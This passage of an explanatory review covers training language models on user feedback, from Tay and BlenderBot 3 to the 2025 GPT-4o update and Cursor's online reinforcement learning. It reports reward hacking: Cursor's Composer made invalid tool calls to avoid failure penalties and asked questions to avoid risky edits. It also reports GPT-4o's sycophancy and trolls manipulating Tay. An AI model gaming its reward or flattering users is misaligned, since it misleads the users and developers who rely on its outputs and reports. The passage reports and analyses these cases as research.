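Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models on praise and complaints alone. Vicuna-7B's score on a test of complex requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B, which started much lower, mostly improved.

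### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues expected to do better by using what the complaints said. They took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once taking into account the old answer and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned smaller models on 20,000 of these new answers, each paired with the original request. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat. The short questions come from the MT-Bench test and the complex ones, about five times as long, from WildBench, which uses a different scale.

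| Training answers | Short, Vicuna | Short, Mistral | Complex, Vicuna | Complex, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on short questions but clearly worsened results on complex ones. Training on LMSYS data also worsened results on complex questions, and it improved results on short ones only for Vicuna.

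One likely reason is that training pairs the improved answer with the user's original request. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon and then says it should be vegan. The model is trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, although the user hadn't yet asked for one, so it learns to guess at unstated wishes. This may help with a short, vague question, but it can do harm when the user has already spelled out what they want in a long request. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar.

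Mislabelled data may have contributed too. On fully labelled conversations, only 61% of what the automatic detector marked as feedback really was feedback. Many of the "complaints" used for training were probably ordinary follow-up questions.

### The reply

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it is flawed. They first had a model judge whether everyone who asked the same question would want the change a complaint requested, and kept the 48% of complaints that passed.

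Two models then revised 1,000 of the criticised answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Both fixed considerably more of the problems when they saw the complaint. But when a judging model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions, it more often preferred the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

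The team's explanation is that a judge tends to miss the same errors that a model can't fix without help. They tested this by planting errors in good answers. One edit removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by a smaller model, only one of which fixed the error. It picked the fixed answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but 72% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix. Models that revised without feedback also focused more on style, which judges seem to reward.

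The planted errors are the strongest part of the reply, because the right answer is known. The small model repaired more of them as the feedback became more specific. It repaired 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it.

The evidence from real complaints is weaker. A model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and when people checked 63 of its verdicts, agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. Kappa can be low when nearly every verdict is the same, so raw agreement may have been better than 0.24 suggests. Still, the shares of real problems that the two models fixed are only rough estimates.

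The comparison was also uneven, because the model that checked for fixes had the user's complaint and the judge choosing between the two revisions did not. The judge had to infer from the request alone what the user was unhappy about, so at least some of its choices may have been reasonable without the complaint.

Liu and colleagues had tried showing the complaint to the model that scored their answers. When the model was not shown the complaint, answers that used the complaint beat answers written from scratch only 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When the model was shown it, those answers won 48% and 44% of the time. Hiding the complaint therefore explains most of the apparent failure of feedback, as the reply would predict, but even when it was shown, the two kinds of answer did only about equally well.

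The reply tested revisions but trained no models, so it doesn't explain why training on complaints hurt performance on complex questions. GPT-4's biases may have played a part, since it graded those answers, but it also graded the answers to short questions, where complaints helped. A complaint is probably good evidence about the answer it refers to, but that doesn't settle whether it should change the model's answers to other people.

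### Learning from a reply token by token

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on a user's reply without writing a new answer or scoring the old one. A pretrained model can usually make sense of a complaint once it has read it. The method, a form of *self-distillation*, uses this ability by training the model to answer as it would have if it had seen the complaint in advance.

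Suppose the conversation so far is x, the model's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the user replies with o. The training program calculates how probable the model finds each token of its answer given x. It then adds o to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. Each token gets the score

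Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns. The score is positive if the reply makes the token more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Training then adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, this time without o in the prompt.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

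| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer went wrong. Once the model has written "YES" and the comma, the rest of the sentence is about as predictable as before. Making the comma less likely makes the main alternative, ending the message after "YES", more likely, so the model is more likely to stop after one word the next time somebody asks for a one-word answer. A single penalty for the whole answer would also have made "YES" less likely, although that word wasn't the problem.

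If the model wrote the answers itself, these updates on average reduce the *KL divergence* (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between its two sets of probabilities. In effect, the model is both teacher and learner, but only the teacher sees the user's reply. The learner has to predict how reading the reply would change its answer, whereas Song and colleagues' learner, described earlier, had to predict the critique.

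An irrelevant reply from the user should do little harm. When the user responded to a draft email by asking what 27 times 4 is, the scores were close to zero throughout. When the user asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative scores.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection of roughly 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. The researchers also trained one model on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

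| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After, selected | After, random | Qwen3-4B before | After, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard requests, mostly maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

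The gains for Qwen3-8B were small but appeared on every test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained most on open-ended requests, but it also had the only clear loss from training on the selected conversations, on maths and code. Two Olmo models gained at most 1.8 points on any test. The improvements didn't come from copying the logged answers, since ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, as expected when a newer model imitates older ones.

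The method worked much faster with a single simulated user who always wanted the same thing. When the user preferred brief, casual answers, a judge favoured the trained Qwen3-4B over the original more than 85% of the time after 50 replies. When the user's preference reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 replies and retained the earlier ones. In each test, however, the same model played the user and judged the replies.

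### Deciding where a correction applies

The vegan pasta example is still a problem for self-distillation. If the reply makes bacon less probable, training will make bacon a little less probable for everyone who asks for a pasta recipe.

Jin and colleagues, a group at Meta that includes Weston, train a model to tailor its answers to each user. A model summarises each user's preferences from past conversations. When the user complains about an answer, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights rewrites it to address the complaint, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original when given that user's summary. The model can thus learn to offer vegan recipes to people whose summary says they are vegan. Preferences differed a good deal among 5,000 WildChat users, of whom 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow.

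For the many requests that draw no complaint, the model writes 64 answers, and a ready-made reward model, given the user's summary, picks the best and the worst for training. This second method produced the group's most striking result, a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval, but the users' reactions affected it only through the summaries. The group also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% by training on rewrites. In that experiment, simulated users pointed out mistakes that human annotators had already located.

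So neither number measures what real complaints contribute. Both methods beat the alternatives at personalisation and following instructions in a test built from WildChat, and human raters broadly agreed. But the group had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the log with Llama's while keeping the users' messages, so a user's request for more statistics, for example, might follow an answer that already had plenty.

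Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published in August, sort the corrections themselves. Suppose the user replies that the pasta recipe leaves out the boiling time, that it should be vegan, and that she would also like a poem about Naples. Their method splits the message into separate points and compares each with the original request:

- A point is a *Fix* if every fully valid answer to the request would have to satisfy it. The boiling time is one.
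- It is a *Spec* if it is compatible with the request but a valid answer could do without it, like the vegan ingredients.
- It is a *Null* if it gives no reliable guidance on the original request, like the poem.

Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Self-distillation trains them into a small set of extra weights, using only the Fixes as the future message and penalising drift from the original model. Specs are used to train a second set of extra weights, which takes the request and the finished answer as input and outputs either a suggested change or no change. If there is a suggestion, the main model revises the answer once. Nulls have no effect on training.

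For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points in the real feedback were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. If that sorting is roughly right, about four fifths of what users say in reply should not change how the model answers by default. A model did the sorting, though another model agreed with about 84% of it.

| Qwen3-8B trained on real feedback | AlpacaEval | Exact instructions | Knowledge and reasoning |
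|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.5 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation from whole replies | 41.8 | 79.8 | 60.5 |
| Fixes and Specs both in the default behaviour | 44.6 | 82.9 | 62.2 |
| Full method | 47.7 | 86.4 | 62.2 |

The third row supports the idea best. When Li and colleagues trained the optional changes into the default behaviour too, almost all the gain disappeared. Training the second set of weights to leave good answers alone also mattered. Without examples of this, the score for exact instructions fell to 72.2, apparently because the model kept revising answers that already met the instructions.

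The result in the second row conflicts with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that self-distillation improved the same model. Li and colleagues used a different selection of WildChat conversations and trained only a small set of extra weights, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Even before training, Qwen3-8B scored 49.3 on AlpacaEval in one paper and 44.5 in the other. That gap is larger than either team's reported gain, so the size of these improvements is quite uncertain.

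Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback from a simulated user. A model judged whether each message was relevant to the answer, supported by it, specific, and actionable. The simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97% of tasks and the real feedback in 50%. Matching the two sets by type of task hardly changed the gap. Results with simulated users, including the quick success with 50 replies, probably overstate how fast a model would learn from real users.

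### Old models and unknown users

The logs contain complaints about mistakes models made in 2023. Current assistants make fewer of those mistakes and people give them harder work, so the mix of complaints has surely changed, as it has before. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their count with an earlier one by Petrak and colleagues, who labelled conversations with a 2019 chatbot. A sample of 100 of those conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, less than half the rate in LMSYS. People may not bother to correct a program that seems unable to understand them. They might correct an assistant more often, or try to manipulate it, if they knew it was learning from them.

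Because the users are anonymous, researchers cannot ask them whether a revised answer would have satisfied them, so both sides of the dispute rely on models to judge the answers. A better test would show the revised answer to the person who complained, while they still remember what they wanted.

No one knows how often the users were right, either. The filter in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tests whether other people would want the same change, and a widely shared misconception could easily pass. Li and colleagues come closer to measuring correctness by checking whether the answer supports the complaint. Their model judged 73% of real replies relevant to the answer, but only 64% both relevant and supported. A model that shares the user's misconception would miss the error too.

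Training on a log also differs from interactive learning because the trained model never talks with the users who complained. Studies of logs show that models can learn from old conversations, but not whether those users would stop complaining or whether what the model learned would last through weeks of further updates.

Learning from user replies doesn't replace pretraining, because self-distillation works only on a model that already understands replies such as "I said YES or NO only". User replies could plausibly replace some of the paid ratings that developers collect after pretraining. But none of these studies compares user replies with an equal number of annotator ratings, so we don't know how many replies it would take to replace one rating.

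The amount of data involved also makes the method look more like ordinary training than like a teacher with a pupil. WildFeedback's conversations are the 3% of a very large log that passed a filter, and training on 50,000 replies from them moved Qwen3-8B's scores by a point or two on most tests. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many replies in minutes, so these conversations are an easily collected and constantly renewed source of massive data. The closest thing to teaching by one person was a model that learned a simulated user's taste in writing style from 50 replies.

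## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users

The best-known early case of a deployed agent learning from its users ended within a day. When a company retrains a deployed agent on its users' reactions, those users then talk to the changed agent, and researchers can't reproduce that interaction by studying old logs.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay imitated the way a 19-year-old woman talks and used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours, trolls had got Tay to post racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat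 Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised by Friday.

These accounts don't establish how the abuse got into Tay's posts. The trolls' messages might have changed its weights, or Tay might have stored their sentences and reused them with other people. It might also have learned nothing and only imitated whoever it was talking to, which would have made it abusive to abusive users. Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot that learns from its users within hours, but weak evidence about how such an attack affects any particular learning method.

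### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

Weston's group at Facebook spent the following years on the same problem. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk. After each message from the user, the chatbot predicted whether the user was satisfied. If so, it saved the message as an example of a human reply to imitate. If not, it replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. In retraining, the chatbot also learned to predict these answers, a form of forward prediction.

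The chatbot used the user's reaction to decide when to ask for feedback, which worked much better than asking when the model was uncertain. A satisfaction predictor trained on only 1,000 examples scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best uncertainty rule scored 0.56. Uncertainty is a poor sign of a mistake in small talk because a model can assign similar probabilities to two good replies, such as loving seafood and hating it.

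Hancock and colleagues tested how often the chatbot could pick a person's real reply from 20 options. A version trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people scored 30.3%. Adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 users' answers to its apology raised this to 39.7%, about the same as a version trained only on 60,000 examples from conversations between people (39.1%). For a version trained on all 131,000 available examples of human conversation, the same additions raised the score only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

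About 20,000 user answers to the chatbot's apology helped as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, presumably because each answer concerned a mistake the chatbot had just made. Training on the chatbot's own replies lowered the score from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when Hancock and colleagues kept only replies that the predictor had rated as satisfactory.

"Deployment" is a generous word for this experiment, because the users were crowdworkers paid to chat.

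### A game that recruited its own teachers

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released a free role-playing game called LIGHT, in which a player and a model each play a character in a fantasy world. Each speaks six lines, and the player earns stars for staying in character. The player can then start another conversation or leave. By the time they froze the data, 13,188 people had played.

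Facebook paid for advertisements but not for the players' time. A line from a player cost about a fifth as much as a line from a crowdworker. It was also more useful for training the model to talk to players, so Facebook could match the accuracy it got from the whole crowdworker collection for less than an eighth of the cost. After two rounds of retraining, the model picked a player's real next line out of 20 candidates 87.6% of the time, up from 81.6%.

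The model learned by imitating the players, which works in a game because the model and the players have the same job. It would not work for an assistant, because users mostly give instructions and don't want instructions back. LIGHT's low price per training example therefore doesn't apply to the agents most people use.

Unlike many deployed systems, the game had a proper comparison. It assigned a model to each conversation at random and recorded whether the player then started another. Between 68% and 75% did, depending on the model. For the first four rows of the table, Shuster and colleagues averaged over the other differences between the models. The last row compares two versions of the game's menu using the same model.

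| Change | Effect on share of players continuing (points) |
|---|---|
| Adding players' lines to the training data | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Training the model not to repeat the conversation | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Controlling how generic its replies are | +2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Using a model about seven times larger | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Offering three ways to carry on instead of one | +3.3 ± 1.6 |

Learning from players apparently helped, but changing the menu helped more. If Facebook had introduced a retrained model and the new menu in the same week, without random assignment, anyone looking at the totals could have credited the whole increase to learning.

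The larger model failed even though crowdworkers found that it contradicted itself less and stayed on topic more than a smaller one. But they marked its lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. Players' decisions to stay measured how much fun they were having. Maximising fun is reasonable for a game but risky for an assistant that gives advice.

### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, put BlenderBot 3, a general chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Users could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down they could choose a reason from a menu, and the chatbot sometimes asked what it could have done better. Shuster and colleagues cite Tay as a warning, and BlenderBot 3's developers collected the conversations and retrained it in large batches instead of letting it learn while it talked.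 This gave them time to filter out abuse.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. It found that 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, but only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages received one. In 26% of the conversations, a safety filter flagged more than 5% of messages, and the paper classed these conversations as adversarial. The number of hostile users seems to have depended partly on publicity. People who arrived through a small advertising campaign before the launch behaved much better than those who came after the press coverage, many of whom wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta's chief executive.

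Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages. They considered 90% of the messages that users had liked to be good, but also 83% of those that had received no reaction, so a thumbs up added little information. They disagreed with many of the complaints, and considered 38% of the messages that users had marked as off topic to be good, along with 53% of those marked as nonsensical.

Users' thumbs ratings were also less useful than paid labels for predicting whether a message was good. A predictor trained on 94,428 thumbs ratings was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels and 89.2% for one trained on both, with unreliable users removed. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for this test, which favours training on their labels, so the gap may partly reflect differences in taste between them and users.

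Training a small version of the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not significantly improve it. Xu and colleagues got better results when they had the predictor label every message in the log, then trained the chatbot to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. They did this three times with the full-sized model, adding hand-written rules to catch repetition and bad punctuation, and called the result BlenderBot 3x.

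| | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that crowdworkers rated good | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Replies that users liked | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Replies that users disliked | 1.63% | 1.40% |

This is some of the best published evidence that an agent can improve through deployment, because both versions started from the same pretrained model and people judged the results. It doesn't show that users' reactions alone were enough, since the method also relied on paid labels and hand-written rules. The crowdworkers' comparison left out unsafe conversations.

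Xu and colleagues had to deal with safety separately. Training on good and bad labels did not make the small version of the chatbot safer, and its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. They raised that share above 99% by taking user conversations in which the chatbot had misbehaved and adding the right response, a polite change of subject that they wrote themselves.

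### The GPT-4o update

BlenderBot's developers prepared for trolls, but OpenAI's trouble in 2025 came largely from users who meant no harm. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

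OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

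A small calculation shows how a modest new reward can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and an honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from the thumbs, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If the thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more in total when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

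which is true whenever w is greater than 1/3. Below that weight, training favours honesty, and just above it, training favours flattery. Raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 would look like a minor adjustment, but it would reverse what the model learns from questions like this one.

OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the problem more broadly to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

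OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users of the existing version. The users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it because of their reactions.

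OpenAI's test had a comparison group but still failed to catch the model's sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. These measures are close to what the new reward had trained the model to increase, so a model that flattered users successfully would pass. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result. Removing unreliable users, as Meta did, would not have helped much either, because ordinary people were reacting sincerely. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics look good.

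### Retraining several times a day

The company Cursor went furthest in shortening the time between a user's reaction and a change in the model's weights. The Tab feature in its code editor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it if the model is confident enough. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting reactions to it took an hour and a half to two hours.

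The reward has to teach the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests was unchanged, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore, so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

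Tab isn't a dialogue agent, and a keystroke is very simple feedback. Cursor's Composer is closer, since it writes and edits code in response to instructions in ordinary language. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training it on users' reactions, such as whether they kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up. In each cycle, Cursor took billions of tokens from real sessions, converted the reactions into rewards, updated all of the model's weights and tested the result. It could release a new version as often as every five hours.

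Speed matters here because recent feedback concerns the model that Cursor is training, or one very close to it. Older feedback is harder to learn from, and it increases the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps. Hancock and colleagues had also found that their chatbot improved slightly more when they retrained it halfway through collecting answers to its apology, because the later answers then addressed its current mistakes.

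In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The gains are small for billions of tokens of experience, but they may well be worth having in a product with so many users.

Cursor reported two problems in training its coding model, Composer. The model sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that contained an edit fell steeply until Cursor changed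 the reward.

The second case complicates the hope that agents will learn to ask good questions, because an agent that asks more often may have learned to recognize what it doesn't know, or only that questions aren't penalized. Li and colleagues penalized their film network for every question, while Cursor's reward evidently penalized questions too little. Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, which a company can do only if it already suspects what to measure.

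Later results are harder to trace to users. Cursor credits Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. AI Engineer, a conference site, summarises a 2026 talk in which user feedback helps developers decide which tests and practice tasks to build for the next model. Users then influence what the model practises, but the rewards come from the developers' tasks. Companies also choose which improvements to announce, so they are unlikely to report a retraining cycle that achieved nothing.

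### Lessons that stay with one user

In each of these cases after Tay, the developers used lessons from some users to train a model that everyone shared. Many current assistants also save what they learn from a user for that user alone. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, a feature called "auto memory". A mistaken correction saved this way affects only the user who made it.

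Private memory can still do harm. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's favourite theory can keep agreeing with it. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increases flattery in general.

Some companies want to train such lessons into model weights that a smaller group shares. Engram, a start-up founded in 2025, aims to train a team's knowledge into the team's own model, so that it can draw on the kind of company knowledge a long-serving employee has. The founders' longer-term vision, described in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, is for everybody to have a model that is always training. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists partnerships with the note-taking company Notion and Harvey, whose software would search a law firm's past work. Engram's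 work with Microsoft 365 is still a pilot.

In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to teach them which notes to read and when to check the original documents. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat leading general models that had the same notes. This suggests that a stored lesson helps a model more if the model has practised using notes. But nobody corrected the models in conversation, so the result doesn't show that they learn from users.

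A model for one person or one team also has far fewer reactions to learn from. Jackson and colleagues describe Cursor's feedback as so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, but they are still exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A large software company might produce enough feedback for that, but a single user wouldn't, and a personal model would have no feedback from other users to offset a mistaken correction. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated nightly training on one user's reactions and found that it worked only under narrow conditions.

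### Consent and deletion

Users of the research systems gave explicit consent. LIGHT's players agreed that Facebook could publish their conversations, and Facebook told them in the terms not to reveal personal details, which is easier when playing a character. BlenderBot 3 was open only to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. They could untick a box to keep any conversation out of the research data, and Meta tried to remove identifying details from the rest.

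Such rules also prevent a model from learning from people who decline, and the remaining conversations probably contain less about health, money and family than the ones people keep private. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Flattery can do serious damage in those conversations, and users have good reason not to share them.

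The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, so it matters where a system stores what it learns from them. A company can delete a stored note, but to remove a lesson from the model's weights, it may have to go back to an earlier version or retrain the model without that conversation.

Businesses similarly worry about confidential code and documents, since a model that learns one firm's methods could reveal them to a competitor. A separate model for each organisation would avoid this, but each organisation would have to correct mistakes that another had already corrected.

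## Experiments on teachers who are wrong, polite or hostile

Trolls corrupted Tay deliberately, but most of the people who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery meant no harm. A company can rarely find out afterwards which of its users' reactions were wrong, or why. Researchers avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers and deciding in advance how the teachers will be wrong.

### Six causes of error

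*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons why users' feedback can mislead a model. People like to have their views confirmed, they react before the consequences are clear, they can't see everything the model did, and a few of them want it to misbehave. Slips, sincere false beliefs and politeness can also make feedback misleading. The table treats reacting too early and not seeing everything the model did as one cause because they are much alike.

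| Cause | Example | Do more teachers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A manager misreads $430 as $340 | Yes, if the slips are independent |
| False belief | A manager is sure the limit is $450 | Only if most of the others know better |
| Unseen outcome | A customer praises a booking that failed | No, if none of them can see the outcome |
| Politeness | A shopper who got nothing says thank you | Somewhat, if many people react to the same answer |
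| Wish to be pleased | A user likes hearing that a poor business plan is brilliant | No, if most people share the wish |
| Malice | A troll marks abuse as acceptable | Only while honest users outnumber the trolls |

Only slips reliably average out across teachers in the way the theory of noisy answers assumes. Asking more teachers can make a shared error more likely to win the majority. If 60% of people hold the same false belief, a single teacher is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 teachers is wrong about 98% of the time.

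Polite people may thank an agent even after it fails, but they probably do so more often after it succeeds. A hundred reactions to one answer would therefore still show whether it was good, but an agent usually gets only one.

### Learning from a polite shopper

Kongsilp tested how such errors affect a model that retrains every night. The learners were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, tiny by current standards. Each day the learner attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from. At night a program trained a small set of extra weights to imitate those attempts, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. The 127 runs, some a year long, differed mainly in the judge they used.

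Most runs used WebShop, a simulated shop where the learner reads a request, searches for products and buys something. Its score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match 50 requests it never practised on.

When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the learner judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 after one week but only 27 after two. Letting it also consider the user's words didn't help, and those runs averaged 45 after one week and 23 after two. In a year-long version, the five self-judging runs finished at 5 on average, with three at 0, while a run whose judge knew the true outcome finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the extra weights, including some meant to preserve what the learner had already learned, and the self-judging runs declined with all of them.

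Kongsilp then used a separate small model as the judge. It receives the user's request and reaction, but not what the learner did, and classifies the reaction as yes, no or unclear. Its weights stay frozen, so it can't get worse along with the learner. An early version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly. It accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks, yet four of the five runs ended between 34 and 59.

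The next simulated users were more like real people. If the learner bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, often politely. One shopper, who had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, thanked the learner warmly for trying and left. A second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, so the learner trained on an attempt in which it had bought nothing.

Three of the five runs fell to a score between 0 and 3 after learning from one to three of these polite give-ups on the first night, and they never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57. The first night has few lessons, so a single bad one can make up most of the training. A learner that has stopped buying also only fails, and some of those failures bring more polite thanks.

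A larger reader model might not solve this. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the reader's training data mistook half of the polite but unhappy reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. Kongsilp compared this version with an earlier one on 2,622 recorded reactions. The share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

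With this reader, four of five runs were between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that runs with the true outcome reached. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for runs with the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline. A run that used the true outcome but allowed only two lessons a day would test this.

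### How a few false acceptances spoil the lessons

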